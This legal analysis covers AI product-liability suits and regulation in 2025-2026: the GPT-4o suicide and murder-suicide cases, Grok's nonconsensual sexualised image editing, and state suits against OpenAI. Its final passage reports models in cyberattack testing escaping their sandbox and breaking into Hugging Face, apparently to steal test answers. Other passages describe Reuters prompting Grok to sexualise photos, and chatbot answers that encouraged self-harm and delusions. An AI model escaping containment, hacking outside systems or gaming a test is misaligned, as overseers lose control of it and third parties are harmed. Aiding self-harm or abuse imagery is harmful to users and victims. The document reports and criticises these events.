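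Conway's ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind a California court. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so the ruling was never tested in an appeal after a trial. The case is therefore better evidence that a developer may settle than that a court would order it to pay.

Her distinction is hard to apply to GPT-4o. A missing age check is plainly a design matter, but sycophancy reaches the user as words. The families still have the better argument. OpenAI chose the training and rules that made certain kinds of answer likely across millions of conversations, which is closer to engineering than to a publisher's approval of the particular sentences in a book.

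### Two tests for a defective design

A claimant in California can prove a design defect in either of two ways. One is the consumer expectations test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way. The Raines say nobody would expect a chatbot to befriend a child and then give him instructions for suicide.

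That seems obviously right, but the court may not let a jury use this test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to products whose minimum safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI could argue that consumers had no settled expectations of a chatbot in 2024 and that its design involves trade-offs only experts can assess. The Raines would do best to keep their claim narrow, because people can have a firm view on whether a language model should help a child to die even if they don't know how it should handle grief.

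Under the risk-benefit test, the jury weighs the dangers of a design against its advantages. It considers how likely and how serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and how much more expensive or less useful that design would have been. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. This is a big advantage for the families, because OpenAI holds nearly all the relevant data.

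The useful comparison is between GPT-4o as it was and GPT-4o with better safeguards, so nobody has to show that the world would be better off without ChatGPT. OpenAI could point out that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025 and that most came to no harm, but those facts don't show whether better safeguards would have prevented the harm that did occur.

Edelson PC proposes automatic termination of conversations about self-harm, as well as age verification and parental controls. Termination was feasible, since OpenAI already detected the messages and used hard refusals for requests involving copyrighted material. But a system that ends every such conversation would also cut off novelists, bereaved relatives and people whom the conversation was helping. A narrower safeguard looks easier to defend. For example, after several high-confidence warnings, the model could refuse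 all further discussion of methods and connect the user with a person. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raines' suit, which suggests that it could have introduced them earlier.

### Failure to warn

A manufacturer must warn of dangers it knew about or could have known about given the science of the time. The Raines say OpenAI should have told families that users could become dependent on ChatGPT and that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. On the day they sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions".

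The company had evidently learned this before 26 August 2025, but the families must establish when. They must also show that a warning would have made a difference. A line in the terms of use probably wouldn't have changed Adam's behaviour, so the complaint focuses more on his parents, who could have restricted or monitored his use. Habib said of his own son, "If my son knew that there was a risk, he wouldn't have touched it."

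### Causation when users harm themselves

The families have to show that GPT-4o was a substantial factor in the death, but it doesn't have to be the only one. Evidence that Adam had been suicidal for years doesn't defeat the claim by itself, but it gives OpenAI grounds to argue that he would have died anyway.

Californian courts have been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeals court said a careless defendant is liable if their carelessness caused an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, but not if the person who died could still understand and control the act. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent a young man's suicide.

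OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to those counsellors, and the comparison works for a chatbot that merely failed to help. It is much weaker if a jury accepts that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods and discouraged him from turning to his family, because ChatGPT would then have increased the danger he was in.

### Causation when users harm others

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and directed them at her. They also sued Microsoft, alleging that it approved the release of GPT-4o despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. The two companies' joint review of new models may therefore come up in evidence again.

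Adams's estate can sue even though she wasn't the user, because California extends strict liability to injured bystanders. But her son chose to kill her, so the estate has to persuade a jury that violence of this kind was a foreseeable result of a chatbot endorsing a user's belief that people around him were plotting against him.

Soelberg's own estate brought a separate case in federal court, and OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause it because of the state suit. He refused in April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reasoning that the design might encourage self-harm but not violence towards others, or the reverse. He added that what OpenAI knew about each risk might also differ, which affects the duty to warn. The doctrine OpenAI relied on allows federal judges to defer to a state case but doesn't require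 it, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling doesn't decide the merits, and OpenAI now has to defend the same release in two courts that could reach different conclusions.

The suits over shootings rely on an even broader idea of causation. Michigan Public (2026) reported on seven federal suits over the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. The families allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and never told the authorities. OpenAI has said it banned the account in June 2025 but did not see a threat imminent enough to justify calling the police.

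In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Lawyers will probably argue about *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which requires a therapist to take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. ChatGPT isn't a therapist, and OpenAI can't know its users as a therapist knows a patient. On this point the Tumbler Ridge families have a better case than the Florida claimant, since OpenAI had already singled out the account. Their main complaint, though, is about how OpenAI handled a warning long after the launch, so they could win without proving that it should have held back the model.

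### Altman's personal liability

The Raines are suing Altman as well as OpenAI. An executive isn't liable for a company's wrongs just because he runs it, but he can be liable for a wrong he personally directed or took part in. The allegations that Altman chose the launch date and overruled the safety staff are therefore essential to the claim against him.

The allegations against Altman fit a negligence claim better than a strict liability claim, which targets businesses that make and sell a product. Altman could reply that a chief executive has to settle disagreements about release timing and that he relied on colleagues who thought the model was ready. To hold him liable, the Raines would need evidence that someone told him about this kind of danger, or that he cut short the work that would have revealed it. Evidence of a general request for more red-teaming may not be enough.

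### Section 230 and free speech

In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI invoked Section 230, the 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law protects Facebook, for example, when a user posts something defamatory. It is harder to apply to ChatGPT, which composes its own answers, because a company loses the protection if it is responsible even "in part" for creating the content. OpenAI can argue that the model draws on other people's writing and responds to the user's own words. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not cover AI-generated material, though that was not the issue in the case. Character Technologies did not rely on the defence in *Garcia*.

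The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (Daily Journal, 2025) cites legal experts who said the Raine case could depend on it. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court dismissed a suit by parents who blamed Ozzy Osbourne's songs for their son's suicide. But in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the state's Supreme Court held a radio station liable, despite its right to free speech, for a contest that led teenagers to chase a disc jockey across Los Angeles and cause a fatal crash.

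The free speech defence is weaker for ChatGPT than for Osbourne, because ChatGPT was answering one boy who had described his state of mind in detail, while Osbourne recorded a song for everyone and knew nothing about the listener. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech, but she left the question open. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the same argument in the Florida State University litigation.

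The Raines want damages and a court order that makes ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm. Adults have a right to read about suicide, so such a broad order would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than an award of damages for one death.

### Misuse and the terms of use

In its answer, OpenAI also attributed Adam's death to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

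Misuse is a complete defence in California only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it. OpenAI would have trouble showing that here, because it accepted teenagers as users and, according to the complaint, Altman said that young people used ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". The contract does not help much either, because minors can generally cancel their contracts and the parents are suing for wrongful death in their own right. The misuse defence is more useful for reducing damages, since a jury can assign part of the fault to the user. It may also work better against an adult who worked hard to defeat the safeguards.

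### What evidence about the release can prove

The allegations about the launch matter most for negligence, because a negligence claim depends on how the company behaved. The jury can consider the alleged single week of testing, the refusal to allow more time, and the decision to choose the launch date because of a competitor's event. Strict liability depends on the product itself, so a dangerous design can be defective even if the company tested it for a year.

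This evidence can also support punitive damages, which require proof of malice, oppression or fraud. In California, a company owes them only if an officer, director or managing agent was involved in the misconduct or approved it. Altman's role could therefore increase what OpenAI owes even if he pays nothing himself.

California bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability. The Raines could therefore use the parental controls OpenAI added later to help prove a design defect, but not to prove negligence. OpenAI also withdrew the April 2025 update after Adam Raine's death, so the same restriction would probably apply to the withdrawal. Adams and Soelberg died after the withdrawal, so their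 estates can use it more freely.

A developer that ran sensible tests, fixed the problems they revealed and recorded its reasons has good evidence of reasonable care. If a developer found a danger and launched anyway, its test records could be the most damaging evidence against it. Ford's crash tests, which had shown that the Pinto's fuel system was vulnerable, helped the claimants win punitive damages in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981).

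GPT-4o falls between these two situations. Its perfect scores on single questions suggest that OpenAI looked for dangerous answers about self-harm and thought it had dealt with them. A jury might accept this as reasonable for 2024, when testing over long conversations was less common. Or it might conclude that OpenAI should have tested whole conversations because it was selling a conversational product.

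Some developers may decide it is safer to test less, or to write less down. The Tumbler Ridge suits give companies a similar reason not to flag accounts, because OpenAI would look less culpable if it had never flagged the account. But the law gives only limited protection to a company that avoids learning about dangers. Failing to run an obvious test can itself be negligent, and the duty to warn covers dangers the company could have discovered.

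## Grok's image editing and the regulators' response

In late December 2025, xAI began offering an image-editing feature on X that let anyone ask its chatbot, Grok, to alter a photograph of a real person. Within days, people were using it to undress women and, in some cases, children. Competitors' chatbots refused such requests, and critics had warned xAI months earlier that its image tools invited this kind of abuse. xAI therefore doesn't have the excuse that OpenAI can offer for GPT-4o, that the danger appeared only over long conversations its tests didn't imitate.

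### From launch to restriction

xAI had bought X in March 2025, so the chatbot and the social network belonged to the same business. Grok has its own account on X. A user could reply to someone's photograph, tag Grok and ask it to put the person in a bikini, and the Grok account would post the altered picture in the same public thread. In late December, X also added a button for editing images on the site. Neither the person in the photograph nor the person who had posted it needed to agree.

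The requests multiplied around the new year. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026. On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to make image requests to the Grok account, but free users could still reach the same tools through the edit button and the separate Grok app. The British government said the change insulted victims by turning the abuse into a paid service.

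On 14 January, X announced a broader restriction, saying the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X would also block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal, according to To Vima's *EU launches probe into Musk's Grok AI over illegal content*.

Reuters then tested the restrictions. Nine of its reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other, fully clothed, and asked it to sexualise the images. It did so for 45 of 55 prompts in the days around the announcement, and for 29 of 43 in late January. In some prompts, the reporters said that the person pictured had not consented. Reuters found that the public Grok account had mostly stopped posting such pictures, but that the chatbot still made them in private. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical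 requests.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated material still on Grok's platform.

### How many images Grok made

AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, collected about 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January and used AI software to classify them. About 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women, and about 2 per cent showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. The second figure covers all such images, including harmless ones.

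The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, covered a longer period of 11 days, in which Grok produced about 4.6 million images. It classified a random sample of 20,000 with the help of AI, and estimated from the results that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

The estimate of 23,000 images of children is based on roughly 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages could add further error. The researchers also didn't examine the original photographs or prompts, so they couldn't tell how many of the 3 million images were edits of real people without consent. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 as a minimum number of child sexual abuse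 images, which goes too far because the figure is an estimate and the legal definition of such material varies between countries.

The New York Times used a different method and reached a lower total, estimating that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. The difference hardly matters for judging the release, because on any of these counts the feature was producing sexualised images on a huge scale within days of its launch.

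### What xAI knew beforehand

xAI had plenty of warning. In August 2025 it launched an image and video generator, Grok Imagine, with a "spicy" mode for sexual content, and a reporter for The Verge quickly got it to produce topless videos of Taylor Swift. The Midas Project says it warned that month that the generator was a nudification tool waiting for someone to misuse it. xAI's own acceptable use policy banned pornographic depictions of real people, so the company had recognised the risk in writing.

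The Washington Post reported in February 2026, citing unnamed sources, that X's safety staff had repeatedly told managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. CNN had reported in January that Musk was unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left. These accounts come largely from anonymous sources, and no court has tested them.

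Vergnolle cites the Post's reporting that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Comparing team size with user numbers is a little unfair because X had its own moderators, but moderators mostly deal with images after someone has posted them, and someone at xAI had to decide what the model would refuse to make.

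A safeguard was available. Three competitors' chatbots refused such requests, and X itself restricted the Grok account within about three weeks of the launch. No filter would have stopped every attempt, but people got what they asked for by typing a plain request, without needing an obscure jailbreak.

### Whether users alone are responsible

The company has responded by blaming its users. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X's safety account said in early January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. Musk said on 14 January that Grok made images only when users asked, and that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. His second claim could be true even if the estimate of 23,000 is right, because an image can sexualise a child without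 showing nudity.

xAI has since gone to court over this. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported in July that it had sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children.

The company's argument has some merit. The user picks the victim and writes the request, usually knowing that she would object. If he had made the same picture in Photoshop, few people would blame Adobe.

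The comparison with uploading doesn't fit what happened on X, because someone who uploads a picture already has it. Grok's users had only a clothed photograph and a written request. xAI's model made the sexualised image, and the company's own account published it. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a woman in South Carolina who posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on 2 January. The next day she found that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, at a user's request.

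This also makes it harder for X to claim Section 230 protection for the images as other people's content. Because Grok generated the images, it would be hard to argue that it contributed nothing to them, even though X can say that users supplied the photographs and the ideas.

The company's position also makes users responsible only for illegal content. Many of the pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, and such images are degrading but legal in many places. Where asking for one broke no law, the company's position leaves no one responsible for it.

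Punishing users is a poor substitute for a filter, even when the image is illegal. A lawsuit deals with one person after the harm, and many of the accounts were presumably anonymous, while a filter can stop thousands of requests at once. A company can also do both, as xAI was doing by July. Users deserve blame for what they requested, but that doesn't justify xAI launching without an obvious safeguard.

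### Why frontier AI laws did not apply

California's SB 53 took effect during the flood of images but did nothing to stop it, because it covers only catastrophic risks. Laws on intimate images and online platforms were a better fit. A case under an image law depends mainly on what the picture shows and whether the person agreed to it, so nobody has to establish how much computing power went into the model. Platform laws impose duties on whoever runs the service where people see the pictures. Regulators already had staff and investigative powers under these laws and could use them within days.

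The main proceedings are listed below, with dates in 2026.

| Proceeding | Legal basis | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Powers to block online services | Blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January; Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February |
| Ofcom, UK | Online Safety Act | Opened 12 January; still open on 14 October, with no provisional decision |
| California attorney general | Laws on deepfake pornography and child abuse images; UCL | Opened 14 January; cease-and-desist letter on 16 January |
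| Ashley St. Clair | Product liability and public nuisance | Sued in New York in January; xAI then sued her in Texas |
| Women's class action, San José | Failure to build safeguards, among other claims | Filed 23 January; the judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened 26 January; unresolved on 3 December |
| Information Commissioner, UK | Data protection law | Opened 3 February |
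| Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | Searched X's offices on 3 February; summoned Musk to an interview in April |
| Minors' class action, San José | Claims over sexual images of children | Filed in March |

### The Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services where users share content to assess the risk of illegal material, take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom is investigating whether X did these things. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

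The act is much less effective for a standalone chatbot. Ofcom (2026) explained that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the act unless users can share them with each other through the service. Pornographic images are a partial exception, because a provider whose chatbot creates them must check users' ages. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, although it could investigate X over those that the same company's technology posted there. A developer without a social network would have faced less scrutiny for an equally dangerous feature.

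Ofcom had reached no decision after nine months. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom used its own accounts and devices to test Grok on X in February and March. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that in October it narrowed the case to illegal content, after X fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. That fault was not directly related to the Grok reports. The narrower case should be quicker to finish, but Ofcom must still issue provisional findings and give X a chance to respond.

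The Information Commissioner's inquiry may reveal more about the release decision, because it covers xAI as well as X, and Grok's development as well as its deployment. The regulator is examining whether the companies used people's data lawfully and built appropriate safeguards against harmful edited images.

British criminal law already made it an offence to share an intimate image of an adult without consent, including an AI-generated one. On 6 February, soon after the scandal, it also became an offence to create such an image without consent or ask for one to be created. This strengthens the company's case against its users for later images, but many people who made requests in early January could rely on the older law.

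Jess Asato, a Labour MP whom users targeted with fake bikini images, has brought a claim in London. Unlike a regulator's fine, a private claim could lead to a ruling on what the company owes the people in the pictures.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to setting a standard for the launch itself. Very large platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and again before they deploy a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the assessment before deployment among the duties X may have breached. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of global turnover.

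If X made no such assessment, the Commission wouldn't need to prove that any particular image was illegal. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. xAI had also launched Grok 4 without a system card, so outsiders had little information about Grok's risks from either X or xAI.

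X could argue that its reports need not cover Grok because it is a separate service. Vergnolle counters that each variant of Grok is either part of X or a related system that X should have assessed. This is convincing for the Grok account, which replied to users in public threads on X, but less clearly so for the standalone app. The Commission could usefully settle which versions of Grok the reports must cover.

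A decision may take a long time. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in late 2025, followed a two-year investigation into matters unrelated to Grok, including the site's blue checkmarks. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department supports the challenge. X does sometimes change its practices under this law. *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (Le Courrier du Vietnam, 2026) reported in July that the EU had accepted X's measures to fix the breaches behind that fine.

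Meanwhile, Paris prosecutors extended an existing criminal investigation into X's algorithms to cover Grok's sexual deepfakes. According to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites, they suspected by March that Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value. If they could prove this, the lack of safeguards would look deliberate, but such a motive is hard to prove.

### American law

The Take It Down Act of May 2025 is the federal law aimed most directly at such images. It criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate image of someone without consent, including an AI-generated one. It also gives platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't.

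The Take It Down Act was of limited use in January 2026, partly because its removal duty didn't start until 19 May. The act also defines an intimate image as one showing nudity or sexually explicit conduct, which excludes most pictures of women in bikinis. A prosecutor who charged xAI with publishing images that do meet the definition would have to prove that the company did so knowingly, which is difficult when software posts them automatically. The removal duty now helps victims get pictures taken down, but it doesn't require developers to prevent them.

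California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could use broader laws. His letter of 16 January ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing sexual images of children and of adults who hadn't consented, and gave it five days to show what it had done to comply. He relied on state laws on deepfake pornography and child abuse images, and on the Unfair Competition Law. These older laws were more useful to him than SB 53, as older laws were in his later suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion.

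The private suits address the missing safeguards most directly. The plaintiffs in the women's class action allege that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Vergnolle cites an amended complaint alleging that xAI failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails". That could be a strong negligence argument, since the claimants can point to competitors' products that refused the same requests.

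So far, though, much of the dispute has been over where the case should be heard and whether the women must give their names. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes xAI's attempt to move the case to Texas. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported that a judge refused. The court has also allowed the women to remain anonymous because they reasonably feared retaliation, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. AI Law Wiki's *Doe v X.AI Corp* describes the separate suit by three minors, who want to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs Grok turned into sexual images.

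Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, alleges that she complained about sexualised images of herself, including one based on a photograph taken when she was 14, and that Grok kept making more after she was promised it would stop. If she can prove this, xAI can't say that it had no notice of the harm to her. xAI has sued in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her case there.

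### What changed the company's behaviour

Government pressure worked within days, long before any government had decided a case. X imposed its first restriction four days after Ofcom contacted it, and a broader one two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok between the two restrictions. Malaysia's regulator had complained that X's replies to its notices relied mainly on users reporting bad content, and it restored access after X added safeguards.

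These causes are hard to separate. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X* attributes the change of approach to pressure from European regulators. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a law firm's account, also mentions the California inquiry, but Bonta opened that on the day X announced its restriction, so it is a less likely cause. By then, only the Asian blocks had taken users away from the company. The European regulators had made no findings, but they could threaten fines based on worldwide revenue.

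The quick fix was also incomplete. Grok largely stopped posting the images in public, where they embarrassed X and platform laws applied, but Reuters could still generate them in private. Ofcom called X's changes a "welcome development" and continued its investigation. An EU official said the Commission was not convinced.

Minnesota offers clearer evidence of how a specific legal duty can affect a lab's conduct. Its legislature voted 197 to 1 to ban tools that let users make realistic images showing an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photograph didn't. The ban took effect on 1 August, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reported that xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in the state and blocked over 10 per cent more of their image-editing prompts.

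That is awkward for xAI, which told the appeals court that Grok Imagine already had "rigorous protections" against such images. If the protections worked, it is unclear what xAI still had to disable. The company's best answer is that the law also covers images whose subjects have consented, so it had to remove something legitimate. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) covers the challenge.

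xAI's more serious objection is that the ban makes a provider responsible for what users create even if it has safeguards. Since no filter is perfect, a developer might have to give up image editing altogether to be safe. The EU's new ban on nudification tools, which began to apply in December, deals with this better. As Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains, it covers systems that companies market without "reasonable safety measures", so a developer with good filters has a defence.

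Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to suspend the Minnesota law. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his view that xAI would have sued sooner if it had genuinely feared irreparable harm. *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that he also described the ban on providing the tools as "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology".

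On 2 October a federal appeals court blocked Minnesota from enforcing the law while xAI argues that it violates the First Amendment, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026). The law had led xAI to disable the feature. The court has not decided whether xAI is right.

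## State attorneys general against OpenAI

A state attorney general can sue over a company's business practices without finding an injured person or proving what caused the injury. The states therefore avoid much of what makes the families' suits over GPT-4o difficult. Ten American states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026. Nine of them, starting with Florida, mainly accuse the company of deceiving people by telling them its products were safe. California mainly accuses it of endangering the public by running powerful models without adequate safeguards, in tests that involved no customers.

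### Why deception is easier to prove than a defect

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the case the "first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit" against the company, according to National Law Review's *Now Everyone Is Holding the Grenade* (2026). Florida relies chiefly on its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) takes its test for deception from a 2003 Florida Supreme Court ruling. Under that test, a deceptive act is a "representation, omission, or practice" that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment.

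Florida has to identify something OpenAI said, did or left out, and show that it would probably mislead a reasonable customer, who would be worse off as a result. The test is objective, so the state doesn't need a witness who read a particular advertisement and believed it. To get a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, the state must also prove that OpenAI acted wilfully. Florida law counts a violation as wilful even if the company didn't know that its conduct was deceptive but should have known.

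A deception claim doesn't require a defective product. Suppose one company sells a chatbot with no age check and clearly tells parents so, while another has a fairly good age check and advertises it as foolproof. Only the second company has deceived anyone, even though its product is safer and the first company's may be defective.

A deception claim also avoids several defences that the injured families face. The court doesn't have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Section 230 is little help to OpenAI because the company wrote its own marketing. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, even though it might protect a chatbot's answers.

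### The safety statements Florida quotes

Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission". Courts usually treat such language as puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Bad decisions also wouldn't prove the statement false, because a company can make them while sincerely holding safety as a core value.

The line "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", from OpenAI's LinkedIn account, is more useful to Florida. The state alleges that the free version of ChatGPT doesn't verify anyone's age, that parental controls work only if a family chooses to link its accounts, and that even then OpenAI alerts parents only in "limited situations". In response to the later state suits, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes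 after the Hugging Face hack*).

The important words are "by default", which a parent could reasonably take to mean that the main protections work without any action on her part. The statement was probably fair if OpenAI can show that ChatGPT identified most teenagers and restricted what it told them without needing a linked account, but it was misleading if the protections depended mainly on parents switching them on. The word "helps" makes the statement easier for OpenAI to defend, since a safeguard can help without being reliable.

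Florida also complains about reliability. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and OpenAI's advertisements, which showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, did not mention that it makes mistakes. This part of the case looks weaker because ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes, and most adults have probably noticed some. The claim is stronger for health advice, where a user may not discover a mistake in time.

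The allegation most closely related to a release decision is that OpenAI misrepresented its safety testing. Florida relies on the compressed testing of GPT-4o and on Altman's remark at a TED conference in April 2025 that OpenAI learned to build safe systems by deploying them "while the stakes are relatively low". The state presents this as an admission that the company tested its products on the public. But Altman said it openly, so it is better evidence that the release policy was questionable than that OpenAI concealed it.

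Florida also alleges that OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, and delivered 1 or 2 per cent. The figure makes the promise easier to check, but OpenAI's July 2023 announcement offered 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, so a small share in the first year doesn't prove that the promise was false. OpenAI's decision to dissolve the team in May 2024 looks worse. Florida still has to connect the broken promise to consumers, and few parents choose a chatbot based on how its maker allocates computing power.

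Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give "advice on committing crimes", to show what the company knew. OpenAI can answer that it published the warning. This is a partial defence at best, because the disclosure doesn't correct the impression an advertisement leaves on a parent who will never read the report.

### Florida's other claims and the case against Altman

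Florida brings ten counts against OpenAI. Four rely on the state's trade practices act, and the others include negligence, strict product liability, fraud and public nuisance. Florida added the others because the act excludes claims for personal injury or death, and the state describes several deaths, including those in the Florida State University shooting. It can use the deaths as evidence that OpenAI's safety claims were false, but it needs another legal basis to recover damages for them. The state is an unusual claimant for such damages, since the victims' families can bring their own suits.

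Florida sues Altman personally on every count except fraud. An individual is liable under the state's trade practices act if he took a direct part in the deception, as a Florida appeals court held in *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008). The state alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review. It also briefly describes his conduct at two earlier companies, but whether he misled business partners in 2018 has almost no bearing on whether OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT. The relevant evidence would show that he wrote or approved a particular safety claim while knowing about test results that contradicted it.

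### Eight more states

On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. They share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The main charge is again that OpenAI overstated its safety, especially when addressing parents.

These states argue that some of OpenAI's conduct, as well as its advertising, helped create a false impression of safety. They cite its nonprofit origins, its pledge of computing power for safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. The age ratings may be the best example, because parents use them to decide whether a child should use an app, and a rating implies that somebody has judged the app suitable for that age. The states also say that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent,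 a claim Montana pursues under its privacy law.

Bernard and Hendrix compare these cases to the states' suits against Meta over social media, which led to a large settlement in August 2026. The resemblance helps explain the strategy of suing in many states, which puts pressure on OpenAI to settle even if some of the claims are weak. Nine courts, including Florida's, will consider much the same evidence, each under its own state's law, so if OpenAI wins in Idaho, it still has to defend itself in Kansas.

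The eight states also complain about computer crimes committed by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Iowa's separate count over OpenAI's testing of such agents comes from an incident in July and has little to do with what the company told parents.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. It had deliberately switched off the classifiers that stop its public products from assisting with dangerous hacking, and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

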